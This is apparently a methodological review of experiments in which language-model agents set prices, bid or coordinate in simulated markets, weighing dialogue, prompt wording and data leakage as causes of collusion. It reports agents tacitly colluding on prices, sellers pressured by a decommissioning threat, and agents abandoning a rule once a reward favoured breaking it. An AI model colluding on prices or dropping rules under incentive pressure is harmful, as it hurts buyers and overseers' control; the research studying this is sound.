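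With the cooperative prompt, all the players in each of the 15 runs chose the same number after one round of talking. Wu and colleagues conclude that communication led agents with the default prompt to cooperate spontaneously. The default prompt did produce less cooperation than the explicit instruction, but it also discourages cooperation by telling agents that they need not follow each other's ideas. The cooperative prompt omits that sentence, which may explain some of the difference.

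The cooperative runs are better evidence for the role of dialogue than the comparison between prompts is. All of them included the instruction to cooperate, but their variance dropped to 0 only when the agents could talk. Agents told to cooperate still need a way to settle on the same number. The uncooperative runs suggest that the instruction also has a separate effect. Their variance was larger at every amount of discussion, apparently including none, and without discussion the instruction can only have affected the agents' choice of number.

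Players lose nothing by cooperating in the guessing game, because every winner gets the full prize. In a market, a firm that keeps its price high gives up the profit it could make by undercutting its rivals, so a prompt that works in the game may be less effective there.

Wu and colleagues also tried a selfish persona in a simulated evacuation, where 100 agents leave a room with three exits. After 30 rounds, an average of 92.2 agents had escaped when they could talk and 88.4 when they could not. When they could talk but their prompt described them as selfish and unwilling to help, 87.4 escaped. The persona seems to have cancelled the benefit of dialogue, although these are averages of five runs with no published spread. There was no test of selfish agents that couldn't talk, so it is unclear whether the persona made their messages less useful or their own decisions worse.

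### Encouraged cooperation in the duopoly

In the pricing market, Wu and colleagues compared the first 200 rounds under the default prompt and under one that encouraged cooperation, with an open channel in both. The encouraged firms sent cooperative messages from the start, while the default firms needed many of their first 50 rounds of conversation to reach an agreement. The encouraged firms' prices also rose faster, fluctuated less and reached the cartel price of 8. Wu and colleagues take the slower agreement under the default prompt as an indirect sign that cooperation there came from communication. They also argue that the slow rise counts against background knowledge as the cause, but that is a separate claim that needs its own tests.

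The paper prints the duopoly's default prompts but not the encouraging sentence, which could be anything from a mild remark about mutual benefit to something close to an order to fix prices. Its position matters too, since it would affect the messages if it were in the conversation prompt and the price directly if it were in the pricing prompt. The paper also shows only one price curve for each version and has no uncooperative version of this market.

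Over a longer period, the default firms with a channel also end close to 8. The encouragement therefore changed how quickly and steadily prices rose, but had little effect on where they ended. A researcher who measured only the final price would have found almost no difference and, by the logic of the design, would have suspected a hidden instruction. The simpler explanation is that firms gain nothing by going above the cartel price, so the instruction had no room to raise the final price further. The experiment needs a measure without this ceiling, such as the number of rounds until both prices stay above 7.5, and the experimenter should choose it before the first run.

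### Why slower agreement does not identify the cause

A slow rise under the default prompt doesn't favour dialogue over the other candidate causes, because all of them predict it. Firms would need time to negotiate. Firms that learn from the price history need time to try different prices and see how the rival reacts. Firms that rely on background knowledge may know that a common high price is profitable but still have to find it, because they aren't given the demand function. A weak hint in the prompt would also work more slowly than an open instruction.

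The encouragement can also change what a firm writes to its rival, how it interprets the reply, what it puts in its strategy notes and which price it picks. A firm with this instruction might raise its price without reading any messages.

Wu and colleagues don't report results for encouraged firms with the channel closed, which would separate these effects. If those firms reached 8 just as fast, the instruction would not need dialogue to work. If they stayed near 7, where silent firms usually settle, the instruction would need dialogue to have its full effect, and the case that communication matters would be much stronger.

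Their program allows a finer test because it asks for messages, strategies and prices in separate calls to the model. An experimenter can put the encouraging sentence in the conversation prompt alone, so that any effect on prices has to pass through the text of the conversation. The experimenter could also encourage only one firm. If the other firm's price then rises straight after their first conversation, before either has seen the other change its price, the encouraged firm's messages are the likely cause.

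### What default prompts already contain

A prompt can affect how much agents cooperate even if it doesn't ask them to. Han and colleagues told each firm that the game was not zero-sum and that its goal was "not beating the other player", which may have hinted at cooperation. Wu and colleagues' printed prompt lacks this line. Both prompts also introduce the task as a game between two players over multiple rounds, which is the standard setting for theories of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues' default prompt directly invites sellers to use background knowledge, by asking them to plan each price with "prior research of game theory, logic, and market economics". It also reminds them to balance high margins against making trades, which could discourage collusive prices.

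Deleting a suspicious sentence may not make a prompt neutral. When Han and colleagues removed the encouragement to explore, their silent firms hardly tried new prices. When they replaced it with an instruction to price aggressively, the firms reacted to even small price cuts. Firms that don't explore have little chance of finding a collusive price, so a sentence about exploration can affect collusion even though it has no obvious connection with cooperation.

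### Two innocuous wordings without a channel

Fish and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that ordinary wording matters. In a market with no communication channel, they compared the profitability prompt (P1 in the paper), which warns against undermining profitability, with the undercutting prompt (P2), which includes a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

| Prompt and model | Runs | Average price | Price index | Average profit | Profit index |
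|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability, GPT-4 | 21 | Above 1.689; some runs above 1.92 | Above 0.49 | Near 33.75 | Near 1 |
| Undercutting, GPT-4 | 21 | 1.689 | 0.49 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| Undercutting, with early profit preferred, GPT-4 | 12 | 1.685 | 0.48 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| Profitability, GPT-5.2 | 21 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 27.19 | 0.43 |

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47, but prices were much higher with the profitability prompt. Fish and colleagues compared the two prompts with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. They used only one firm from each run because the two firms react to each other, so their results aren't independent. If the wording made no difference, a price gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 100,000 experiments. The evidence for a difference in profit is weaker (p < 0.05).

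The effect of wording also appeared when demand varied randomly from round to round (p < 0.001). When one firm sold a better product, the difference was in the same direction but only marginally significant, with 12 runs per prompt.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, the GPT-5.2 rerun uses only the profitability prompt, so it does not test whether the prompt's wording still matters. Garra's comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 is better evidence of that. The GPT-5.2 profit figures also suggest less orderly collusion than the average price does. If both firms had charged the average price of 1.79 in every round, they would have scored about 0.9 on profit, but the actual score was 0.43. The median price of 1.72 scores 0.56 and the median profit of 29.19 scores 0.60, so a few runs with very high prices probably account for much of the mismatch.

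The two prompts differ in more than the phrases about profitability and undercutting. The undercutting prompt also permits "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and includes an instruction not to settle on a strategy too early. Any of these phrases could have lowered prices, so the experiment shows only their combined effect.

Fish and colleagues isolated the effect of a phrase more cleanly in an auction. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. The prompts differed only in whether they reminded bidders that lower bids mean lower payments or that higher bids are more likely to win. Over 12 runs of each version, bidders earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value with the first reminder and 0.6% with the second. Competition should drive this profit to about zero, so the choice between two true and fairly obvious reminders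 was enough to determine whether the bidders competed.

Instructions can also fail to have the effect theory predicts. A firm that cares less about later profit should find collusion less attractive, so Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt's goal to state a preference for earlier profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, and Fish and colleagues speculate that discussing the future made the model consider it more. Keppo and colleagues removed the markup by telling agents to care only about the short term. Their instruction was much stronger than a preference for earlier profit, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

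The effect of an instruction depends on the rival's instructions. Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profitability prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. The firm with the profitability prompt charged more than its rival but earned less. It charged less than it would have against a rival with the same prompt. An experimenter who changes both prompts at once therefore measures each firm's response to its own prompt together with its reaction to the other firm.

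### Pressure from a chief executive

Agrawal and colleagues tested a much less subtle instruction in their double auction. They added a message to the sellers' prompts, supposedly from the chief executive, saying that buyers needed the metal and that inventory was limited. It also said that sellers would be scored on the average price of their closed trades and decommissioned if they failed to keep healthy margins. The mean trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26, and the 95% intervals are far from overlapping. This $5.74 increase is about twice the $2.81 difference between sellers with and without a channel.

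This message may have raised prices without making the sellers collude. It threatened sellers over the average price of their trades, which gives each seller a reason to refuse low-priced trades even if it ignores the others. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that sellers under pressure may simply be more reluctant to lower their prices. The profit figures are consistent with this explanation. The sellers earned $377.81 in total, compared with $450.60 without the message, although the intervals overlap. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests about 23 trades per session instead of 43.

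The channel was open with and without the pressure message, so the experiment can't show whether the pressure worked through dialogue. The timing suggests that the early effect did not require dialogue. The judge model gave the pressured sellers very high coordination scores from the start of the session, and messages between sellers arrive only one round after they are sent.

Pressure also outweighed the threat of punishment. When sellers received both the warning about an overseer and the chief executive's message, the mean trade price was $96.16, almost the same as with the message alone and about $10 higher than with the warning alone.

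### Prohibitions and the removal of an objective

A prompt can also forbid collusion. Cahyono cites an experiment in Cournot markets, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. A rule against collusion worked unreliably there when it appeared only in the prompt, while an enforced rule worked. In his own code-checking game, agents usually stopped following the rule about complete logs once a reward favoured accepting. How well a prohibition works therefore depends on the agents' other incentives.

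When a prompt forbids collusion, its effect on prices is hard to interpret. If prices stay high, the agents may be ignoring the rule, or they may not think it covers what they are doing. An agent that has never exchanged a message with its rival has some reason to believe it isn't colluding. If prices fall, the agents may have stopped coordinating, or they may be charging less just to be safe. The prompt should therefore name the forbidden conduct, such as discussing future prices, so that an experimenter can check whether that conduct stopped and whether prices changed with it.

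An experimenter can also remove an instruction from agents that are already colluding. When Cahyono removed the instruction to maximise reward, GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate was 59%, compared with 56% when the instruction was present, so there was no sign that the instruction was sustaining the collusion. But he ran this test on only one model, and the agents still had their memories of rewarded collusion. To test whether the instruction helped to start the collusion, an experimenter would have to leave it out from the first episode.

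### A better comparison of prompts

Using several paraphrases of each prompt would make the comparison less dependent on any single wording. In an invented example, four paraphrases of a default prompt lead to prices of 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.4, and four paraphrases of an encouraging prompt lead to 7.3, 7.4, 7.6 and 7.9. The encouragement raises the average price by 0.45, but an experimenter with only one wording of each could have found anything from a fall of 0.1 to a rise of 1. More runs of the same two wordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between those two. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase their task descriptions and found stable behaviour, but the comparison they publish is from the evacuation, not the duopoly.

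The comparison should also include a version of the default prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Your firm moved to a new office last spring," about as long as the encouragement and in the same place. If this sentence changes prices as much as the encouragement does, the encouragement's effect has little to do with cooperation. It is also useful to test an encouragement to compete, with the same grammar and emphasis, to see whether prices follow the meaning of the instruction. The two auction prompts of Fish and colleagues are a good model for this pair of encouragements.

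Each prompt should then run both with and without dialogue.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Default and irrelevant sentence, channel closed | Effect of adding any text |
| Irrelevant and encouraging sentence, channel closed | Effect of the encouragement without messages |
| Irrelevant and encouraging sentence, channel open | Effect of the encouragement, including its effect on what agents say |
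| Channel closed and open, default prompt | Effect of dialogue without an instruction to cooperate |

Testing three prompts, each in four paraphrases, with and without dialogue takes 24 combinations, or 120 runs at five runs per combination. That is a lot for a long simulation. Wu and colleagues put the cost of their duopoly study, which had far fewer arms, at $3,000. An experimenter with a limited budget should cut runs per paraphrase before cutting paraphrases, because extra runs of a single wording can't average out its peculiarities.

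## Testing for background knowledge and data leakage

Because their firms' prices rose slowly, Wu and colleagues concluded that neither background knowledge nor data leakage explained the collusion. Whether this follows depends on what the model is supposed to have known, because "background knowledge" can mean at least four things, each of which would affect prices differently.

| Meaning | What the model brings | What it might do in the linear duopoly |
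|---|---|---|
| General economics | The idea that two sellers earn more if both charge more | Look for a common price above 6 without knowing where it lies |
| Recognition of the game | The knowledge that this is a repeated pricing game | Expect what textbooks describe, such as tacit collusion or price wars |
| Memory of a published result | The outcome of this experiment or one like it | Go straight to 7 or 8 |
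| Shared leaning | A tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice | Charge the same price as its rival from the first round |

Data leakage occurs only when a model remembers a published result. Two copies of a model may also share a tendency that has nothing to do with economics, such as a preference for round numbers.

### What a slow rise in prices rules out

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the firms that could talk to each other took about 200 rounds to reach the cartel price of 8. The researchers argue that agents relying on the model's background knowledge would have sought the best collusive price from the early rounds.

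Even a firm that knows about cartels still has to find the cartel price and learn whether its rival will follow. In the linear market, if one firm alone raises its price from 6 to 8, its profit falls from 3,200 to 2,400 per round, while its rival's rises to 4,000. An informed firm therefore has good reason to raise its price in small steps and wait for a response.

A skilled economist could find the cartel price much faster. Each firm sees both prices and its own sales, so three rounds with sufficiently varied prices are enough to work out a linear demand function. An economist who also assumes that the rival is in the same position can then calculate the cartel price. GPT-4 evidently didn't do this, but its prompts left little room for the arithmetic. The slow rise in prices is evidence against expert use of economics, but GPT-4 could still have had a vague idea that both firms would do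 better at higher prices.

The timing argument works better against memory of a particular price. A firm that remembered a price of 8 could have proposed it in the first conversation, but the early conversations covered broad ranges or avoided prices.

However, the published studies also describe gradual convergence. Wu and colleagues note that their silent firms behaved like the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, and take this as a sign that the model wasn't using prior knowledge of the field. But a model that imitated the literature would also behave this way, so the similarity isn't evidence against leakage. It seems unlikely that GPT-4 paced its prices over hundreds of rounds to match a published curve, but the experiment doesn't show this.

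The same problem is more serious in the number-guessing game. Without discussion, most GPT-4 agents chose 33, with smaller peaks near 0, 22, 50 and 66. This matches the choices of 61,140 people who played the game in the *New York Times* in 2015. Wu and colleagues interpret the match as human-like reasoning in several steps. But the game is famous and its results had been public for years, so the model may have known what people usually choose.

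### The dispute over emergent conventions

A similar question led to an open dispute in 2025 about how conventions form among language-model agents. In the disputed experiment, a program repeatedly drew random pairs of agents from a population and had each agent choose a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw only their own past rounds, but whole populations settled on a single name.

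Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that this convergence was spontaneous. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any known model or theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer predicted that the population would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer can't distinguish agents that form a convention from agents that reproduce what they have read about conventions.

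Barrie and Törnberg's test shows that GPT-4.1 recognized a type of game. In the answer they print, the model describes a coordination game but doesn't name the "naming game", the standard experiment the study had adapted. This is weaker evidence that the model had memorized a particular result, although Barrie and Törnberg use "data leakage" broadly enough to cover both.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, replied to this criticism. They argue that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model uses that knowledge when it plays, and that an agent can't learn from the literature which name to choose, because all the names are equally good.

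They then asked the models whether they were playing against one partner or a whole population. Every model answered "one partner" every time. If agents had believed this and stuck to their first successful name, as the models had recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names, making agreement across the population harder. In the experiment, small groups of agents committed to a rival name could also overturn an established convention. Agents following a fixed script would have ignored these groups.

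These are good arguments against a memorised outcome but less convincing ones against general knowledge. An agent that has learned to choose whatever name has recently worked would join a convention, and would abandon it when enough partners use another name. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the models may know such a rule, but regard it as a natural inference from the prompt.

### What carries over to pricing

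The distinction between recognition and use applies unchanged to pricing, but the argument about equally good names does not, because a pricing market has a best joint price. A large literature also reports that pricing programs end up charging more than the competitive price. An agent can therefore use background knowledge to decide which way to move its price, even if that knowledge doesn't include the exact price.

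In this respect, pricing is closer to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage may be a real obstacle in that game. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models' outputs cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

The argument about populations also fails in a duopoly. With only two firms, the model's assumption of a single partner is correct, and there is no wider agreement that repeating a successful price could prevent.

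The evidence from committed minorities applies partly to collusion. An experimenter could program one firm to hold an unusual price and check whether the other responds. A response would show that the other firm isn't just repeating a remembered price, but it could still be drawing on background knowledge, because textbooks on collusion describe how firms should respond to a rival's price cut.

People bring knowledge to experiments too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes.

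### Asking the model

Asking a model what it knows is the easiest test, but the question has to match the kind of knowledge being tested. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, which tested only their knowledge of general economics. They asked this in September 2025, well over a year after the pricing runs, so the answers show what the model knew at that later date.

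To test for memory, an experimenter should ask for something the model can't work out from the prompt, such as the price firms settled on in the published version of the market. The experimenter should also ask the same question about an invented market as a control. If the model describes results for that market too, its other answers are probably guesses. These questions belong in separate calls to the model, because asking an agent about collusion during a run could prompt it to collude.

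Agents sometimes show that they recognize the situation without being asked. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a version of Fish and colleagues' market with four firms, no communication channel and inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The competitive price was 1.33 and the cartel price was 2.05. DeepSeek's agents used "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of the rounds in which they wrote notes, compared with 23% for Gemini, 21% for Claude and 0.1% for GPT.

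These words were a poor guide to prices. When DeepSeek ran all four firms, they scored 0.24 on the profit index, compared with 0.79 for Claude. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, but the agents still described the result as tacit collusion. An experimenter who relied on their notes would have misclassified these markets as collusive.

### The first price

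Han and colleagues set the opening prices in their duopoly, but Lee's agents chose their own based only on the prompt and the model's training.

| Model in Lee's markets | Average first price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 0.71 |

Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, in 220 cases each. Both prices are well above the cartel price, so a firm that wanted to maximise joint profit would not have chosen them. These opening prices are therefore not strong evidence that the models knew how to collude.

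A simpler possible explanation is that the agents choose midpoints of the numbers in the prompt, which gives a cost of 1 and a permitted range from 0 to 5. The middle of that range is 2.50, and 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the upper limit. Lee doesn't test this, and the match may be a coincidence. Raising the upper limit to 7 would test it, since agents that choose midpoints would then open at 3.50 and 4.00.

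A shared first guess can last for a whole run. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini firms, every firm kept its price at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the firms called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. The prices were identical, steady and far above the competitive level, but the firms had neither agreed on them nor learned that they were profitable.

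First prices also make it harder to interpret how quickly a market settles. Claude's markets settled within 10 to 15 rounds, mostly close to the cartel price, and by Wu and colleagues' reasoning that speed would suggest prior knowledge. But these firms started too high and lowered their prices, so they may have ended near the cartel price because they stopped cutting early.

### Disguising the market

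An experimenter can also change the features that a model might recognize from its training data. The simplest step is to leave the product unnamed, as Fish and colleagues did, but this does not hide the structure of the game.

Fish and colleagues provide a stronger test by running the market at three currency scales. An agent that remembered 1.92 as the cartel price could not use that figure at the largest scale, where a unit costs 10 to make. The published extracts from the agents' plans mention target prices of around $2.25, $7 and $21, which are similar multiples of the three costs, so the agents were not repeating one remembered amount. They could still have remembered a ratio, such as charging about twice the cost, because rescaling leaves ratios unchanged. The price ceiling in the prompt also rises with the currency scale, so an agent that takes its price from the ceiling would pass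 the test.

Translation is another possible way to disguise the game. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) ran the linear duopoly (benchmarks of 6 and 8) in English and Portuguese. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained on additional Portuguese text.

| Median prices of the two firms | Gemini, English | Gemini, Portuguese | Sabiá-3, Portuguese |
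|---|---|---|---|
| No channel, neutral prompt | 6.80 and 6.20 | 7.10 and 7.00 | 7.49 and 7.36 |
| No channel, encouraged to explore | 7.30 and 7.30 | 8.30 and 8.30 | 7.01 and 8.90 |
| Channel, encouraged to explore | 6.79 and 6.82 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 7.02 and 7.21 |

Gemini charged more in Portuguese than in English without a channel, but less with one, and its median prices then fell below the competitive level. (The paper's text describes the Portuguese prices as higher with a channel too, which contradicts its table.) Opening the channel lowered Gemini's prices in both languages, the opposite of what happened with GPT-4.

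Neves and Bussmann report runs that they selected as representative, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even with more runs, a language effect would be hard to interpret. A model can use in Portuguese what it learned from English texts, so similar prices in both languages wouldn't rule out leakage. Different prices could come from the connotations of the translated words, just as small changes in wording affect prices in English.

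The most thorough disguise is an unfamiliar game. An experimenter could keep the duopoly's payoffs but replace firms and prices with two players who each choose a dial setting and receive points. If the players still settled above the competitive setting, the result would not depend on market vocabulary, but the models might have recognised a repeated game with a temptation to cheat. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that superficial changes, such as unusual characters for the options, can hide a game's structure. They would prefer a completely new game, but admit that it is hard to invent one from which we could also learn something interesting about human behaviour.

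### Moving the benchmark prices

Changing the demand function gives a sharper test of memory, because it moves the competitive and cartel prices without any change to the prompt. Suppose the experimenter raises the first number in the linear demand function from 1400 to 2000, so that firm 1 sells

q1 = 2000 − 200p1 + 100p2.

Firm 1's best reply becomes p1 = 6 + p2/4. Both firms charge the same competitive price, so p = 6 + p/4, which gives p = 8, the old cartel price. If both charge p, each earns (p − 2)(2000 − 100p), which is highest at p = 11, the new cartel price.

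An agent that keeps charging a remembered price of 8 would have scored 1 on the collusion index in the old market but scores 0 in the new one, so someone who saw only the new market would think it was competing. An agent that responds to the market as before should keep roughly the same score. If it charged 7 in the old market, it should charge about 9.5 in the new one.

A price of 8 in the new market is still ambiguous, because a firm that was really competing would also charge 8. A third market, with the first number lowered to 1100, resolves this.

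| First number in the demand function | Competitive price | Cartel price | Price at a score of 0.5 | Score of an agent that always charges 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 2 |
| 1400 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 2000 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 |

A competing agent scores about 0 in all three markets, while the score of an agent that repeats a price of 8 falls from 2 to 0. The relative incentives are the same in each market. The cartel price raises profit by one eighth over the competitive level, the best undercut raises it by another eighth, and the patience threshold is 0.53. A change in the agents' score is therefore unlikely to reflect a change in how attractive collusion is.

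Low prices in the market with the higher benchmarks could also reflect slow learning. If all runs open at a price of 2, firms in that market have further to go, and ending a run too early would make them look as if they were held back by a remembered price. If the prompt gives the same price ceiling in all three markets, an agent that bases its price on the ceiling will also look like one that remembers a figure. Varying the ceiling separately from the benchmarks would distinguish the two.

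Han and colleagues' runs with identical products come close to this test. Prices settled just above cost, so GPT-4 wasn't simply repeating a price of 7 or 8. But an agent that passes the test may still be relying on general economic knowledge, because both firms gain from a higher price in all three markets.

### Models that could not have read the study

Dates can rule out some kinds of leakage without any experiment. Han and colleagues published their duopoly experiment in August 2023 using a version of GPT-4 from March of that year, so the model can't have been trained on their results. The same is true of the main runs by Fish and colleagues, which used a GPT-4 version from June 2023, before the first version of their paper appeared in January 2024. GPT-5.2, which they used for the rerun, came out in December 2025 and could have been trained on accounts of the original experiment. Both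 models priced above the competitive level, so knowledge of that paper wasn't necessary to produce such prices.

Neves and Bussmann tested two models that allow a similar comparison. They say Sabiá-3's training data ends in mid-2023, just before Han and colleagues' article appeared, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's ends in August 2024, a year after it. With the neutral prompt in Portuguese, Sabiá-3 charged slightly more than Gemini. If knowledge of the article had raised prices, one would expect Gemini to have charged more, although the models differ in many other ways.

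Release dates can't rule out that a model learned from older sources, such as the 2020 article by Calvano and colleagues or any textbook on oligopoly. To test for this, an experimenter would need a model whose training texts can be searched, or two models trained alike except that one's training data left out the relevant literature. Barrie and Törnberg consider strict control over the training data essential unless the game is new. They also mention measuring how well a model predicts each word of a prompt, since it should predict text from its training data better. This might reveal a copied prompt, but not a familiar idea in new words. Tracing a behaviour to particular training documents is still unsolved, as Fish and colleagues point out when they discuss where their agents' aversion to price wars came from.

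### Copies of one model and mixed markets

In most of these experiments, the same model runs every firm. Tacit collusion requires firms to find a common price and predict each other's reactions, and Lee notes that both should be easier when their rivals use the same decision rule.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this from outside pricing. It tested models on the Amsterdam and Nottingham task sets, in which players try to coordinate without communicating. Models coordinated better with others from the same family, such as successive versions of Llama, although humans still did better on parts of the Nottingham set. But in a market, a firm can gain by deviating from the common choice, so similar models may find the same price more easily without being able to keep it.

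Running different models against each other tests whether collusion depends on this similarity. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and counted a market as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Models running the four firms | Profit index | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
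| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

Mixing models did not generally prevent collusion. Mixed markets averaged a score of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). These averages cover all combinations, including three with two GPT firms that the table omits. Gemini and Claude together earned more than either did alone. GPT firms charged 2.62 on average, well above the cartel price, so their negative score doesn't indicate competition.

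But the markets with two models still contained two copies of each. Only the market with one firm per model had no copies, and its score was close to zero. The low score could mean that collusion requires copies, or it could be due to GPT-5 nano, which was also in that market and kept changing its price. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT firm settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. A market with one Gemini, one Claude and one DeepSeek firm would separate the two explanations.

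A duopoly avoids the problem because a pair of different models contains no copies. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Identical copies therefore don't seem necessary for collusion, at least in that market.

Different models were probably trained on many of the same textbooks, so collusion in a mixed pair doesn't rule out background knowledge. If mixed pairs set lower prices than copies of one model, that wouldn't prove the copies had relied on a shared tendency, because the mixed models may also differ in how well they use the price history. Keppo and colleagues found that giving DeepSeek-R1 agents unequal access to a competitor's past prices was enough to remove most of the markup.

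Lee describes collusion as a property of the model, but his results suggest that it also depends on the rival. DeepSeek firms scored 0.24 among themselves and 0.87 when they shared a market with Gemini. He attributes this to Gemini's high first price. In his account, prices start high, fall for about 30 rounds, and then level off. An experimenter could test this explanation by having the program set every firm's first price, at 1.33 in half of the runs and 3.00 in the other half. If markets with Gemini then settled no higher than the others from the same starting price, Gemini's tendency toward high prices would come mainly from its first guess. If they still settled higher, it would come from how Gemini responds to its rivals.

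## How many runs to make and how to read the results together

Two runs of the same market can end at different prices even with the same model, prompt and opening prices. The model's answers are partly random, and since each firm reacts to the other, one chance price cut in an early round can affect every later round. An experimenter needs to know how much prices vary between runs of the same arm before attributing a price difference between two arms to dialogue. For this reason, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses 30 runs of a simulated online forum that differ only in their random seeds, and criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs.

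### Why a thousand rounds are not a thousand observations

Prices in one round depend on prices in earlier rounds. In the GPT-4 runs of Fish and colleagues, an agent that charged ten cents more in one round charged about five cents more in the next under the profitability prompt, and about three cents more under the undercutting prompt. Treating such related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number before calculating anything else. This could be the average price over the last 50 rounds.

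Suppose an arm has five runs of 200 rounds each. The runs' average prices have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rounds within each run vary around that run's average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Treating all 1,000 rounds as independent gives a standard error (the uncertainty in the arm's average) of 0.01. The correct figure, based on the five run averages, is about 0.13. Longer runs would hardly reduce it, because most of the variation is between runs.

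The same mistake occurs in ordinary tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related observations. These can be more than three times as large as the usual standard errors, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models.

Fish and colleagues avoid this problem when they compare their two prompts, but not when they implant sentences in agents' plans. They count 3,024 prices after the price-war sentences and 4,032 after the undercutting sentences, all from the same 42 runs. Their test treats these prices as independent, which makes the result look too certain. It also ignores that each new price can be compared with an original price from the same round, which probably makes the result look less certain than it should. Averaging the price changes within each run and testing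 the 42 averages would be better.

The right unit of observation also depends on the claim. Twenty runs with one prompt and one model can support a claim about that prompt and model. For a claim about encouraging prompts in general, each paraphrase of the prompt counts as one observation, no matter how many runs it has.

### How many runs each arm needs

Let n be the number of runs per arm, σ the standard deviation between runs of the same arm, and δ the true difference between two arms. The difference between the two arms' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

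A test at the 5% level detects a difference if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving δ = 2.80σ√(2/n) for n gives

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 63. With five runs per arm, an experimenter can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. These figures are slightly optimistic because the formula treats σ as known. Estimating σ from the same runs raises the 16 to 17 and the 1.8 to about 2.0.

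| Study | Size of each arm | Published statistics | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 5 runs | None for the duopoly | 1.8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 10 sessions | Bootstrapped intervals | 1.3 |
| Fish and colleagues | 21 runs | Welch's t-test | 0.9 |
| Cahyono | 15 histories per model, shared by the main arms | Bootstrapped intervals and sign tests | Depends on the pairing |

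Five runs per arm can be enough if the effect is large. If final prices in the GPT-4 duopoly had a standard deviation of 0.3, five runs could detect a difference of about 0.5, well below the reported gap of about 1 between silent and talking firms.

Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions of their double auction, too few to reliably detect a difference in trade price as small as the $2.81 they observed between sellers with and without messages. If their published intervals reflect the variation between whole sessions, the trade price had a standard deviation of about $3.40, and they would have needed about 23 sessions per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

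Experimenters usually estimate σ from a few pilot runs, which gives an imprecise estimate. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.86. Detecting a difference of 0.3 could then take anywhere from 6 to 130 runs per arm. Published results from a similar market may give a better estimate.

### Paired histories

Comparing arms within the same saved history can greatly reduce the number of runs. If the final prices of two continuations of one history have a correlation of 0.8, detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 13 histories, each continued once per arm, instead of 63 separate runs per arm. Continuing each history several times makes the comparison within it more precise but doesn't add to the number of histories.

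Cahyono compared his arms with a sign test, which counts how many histories changed in each direction and ignores those that didn't change. If an intervention has no effect, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the chance that five changed histories all move in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. A two-sided sign test on five changed histories therefore can't reach the 5% level. With six, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031.

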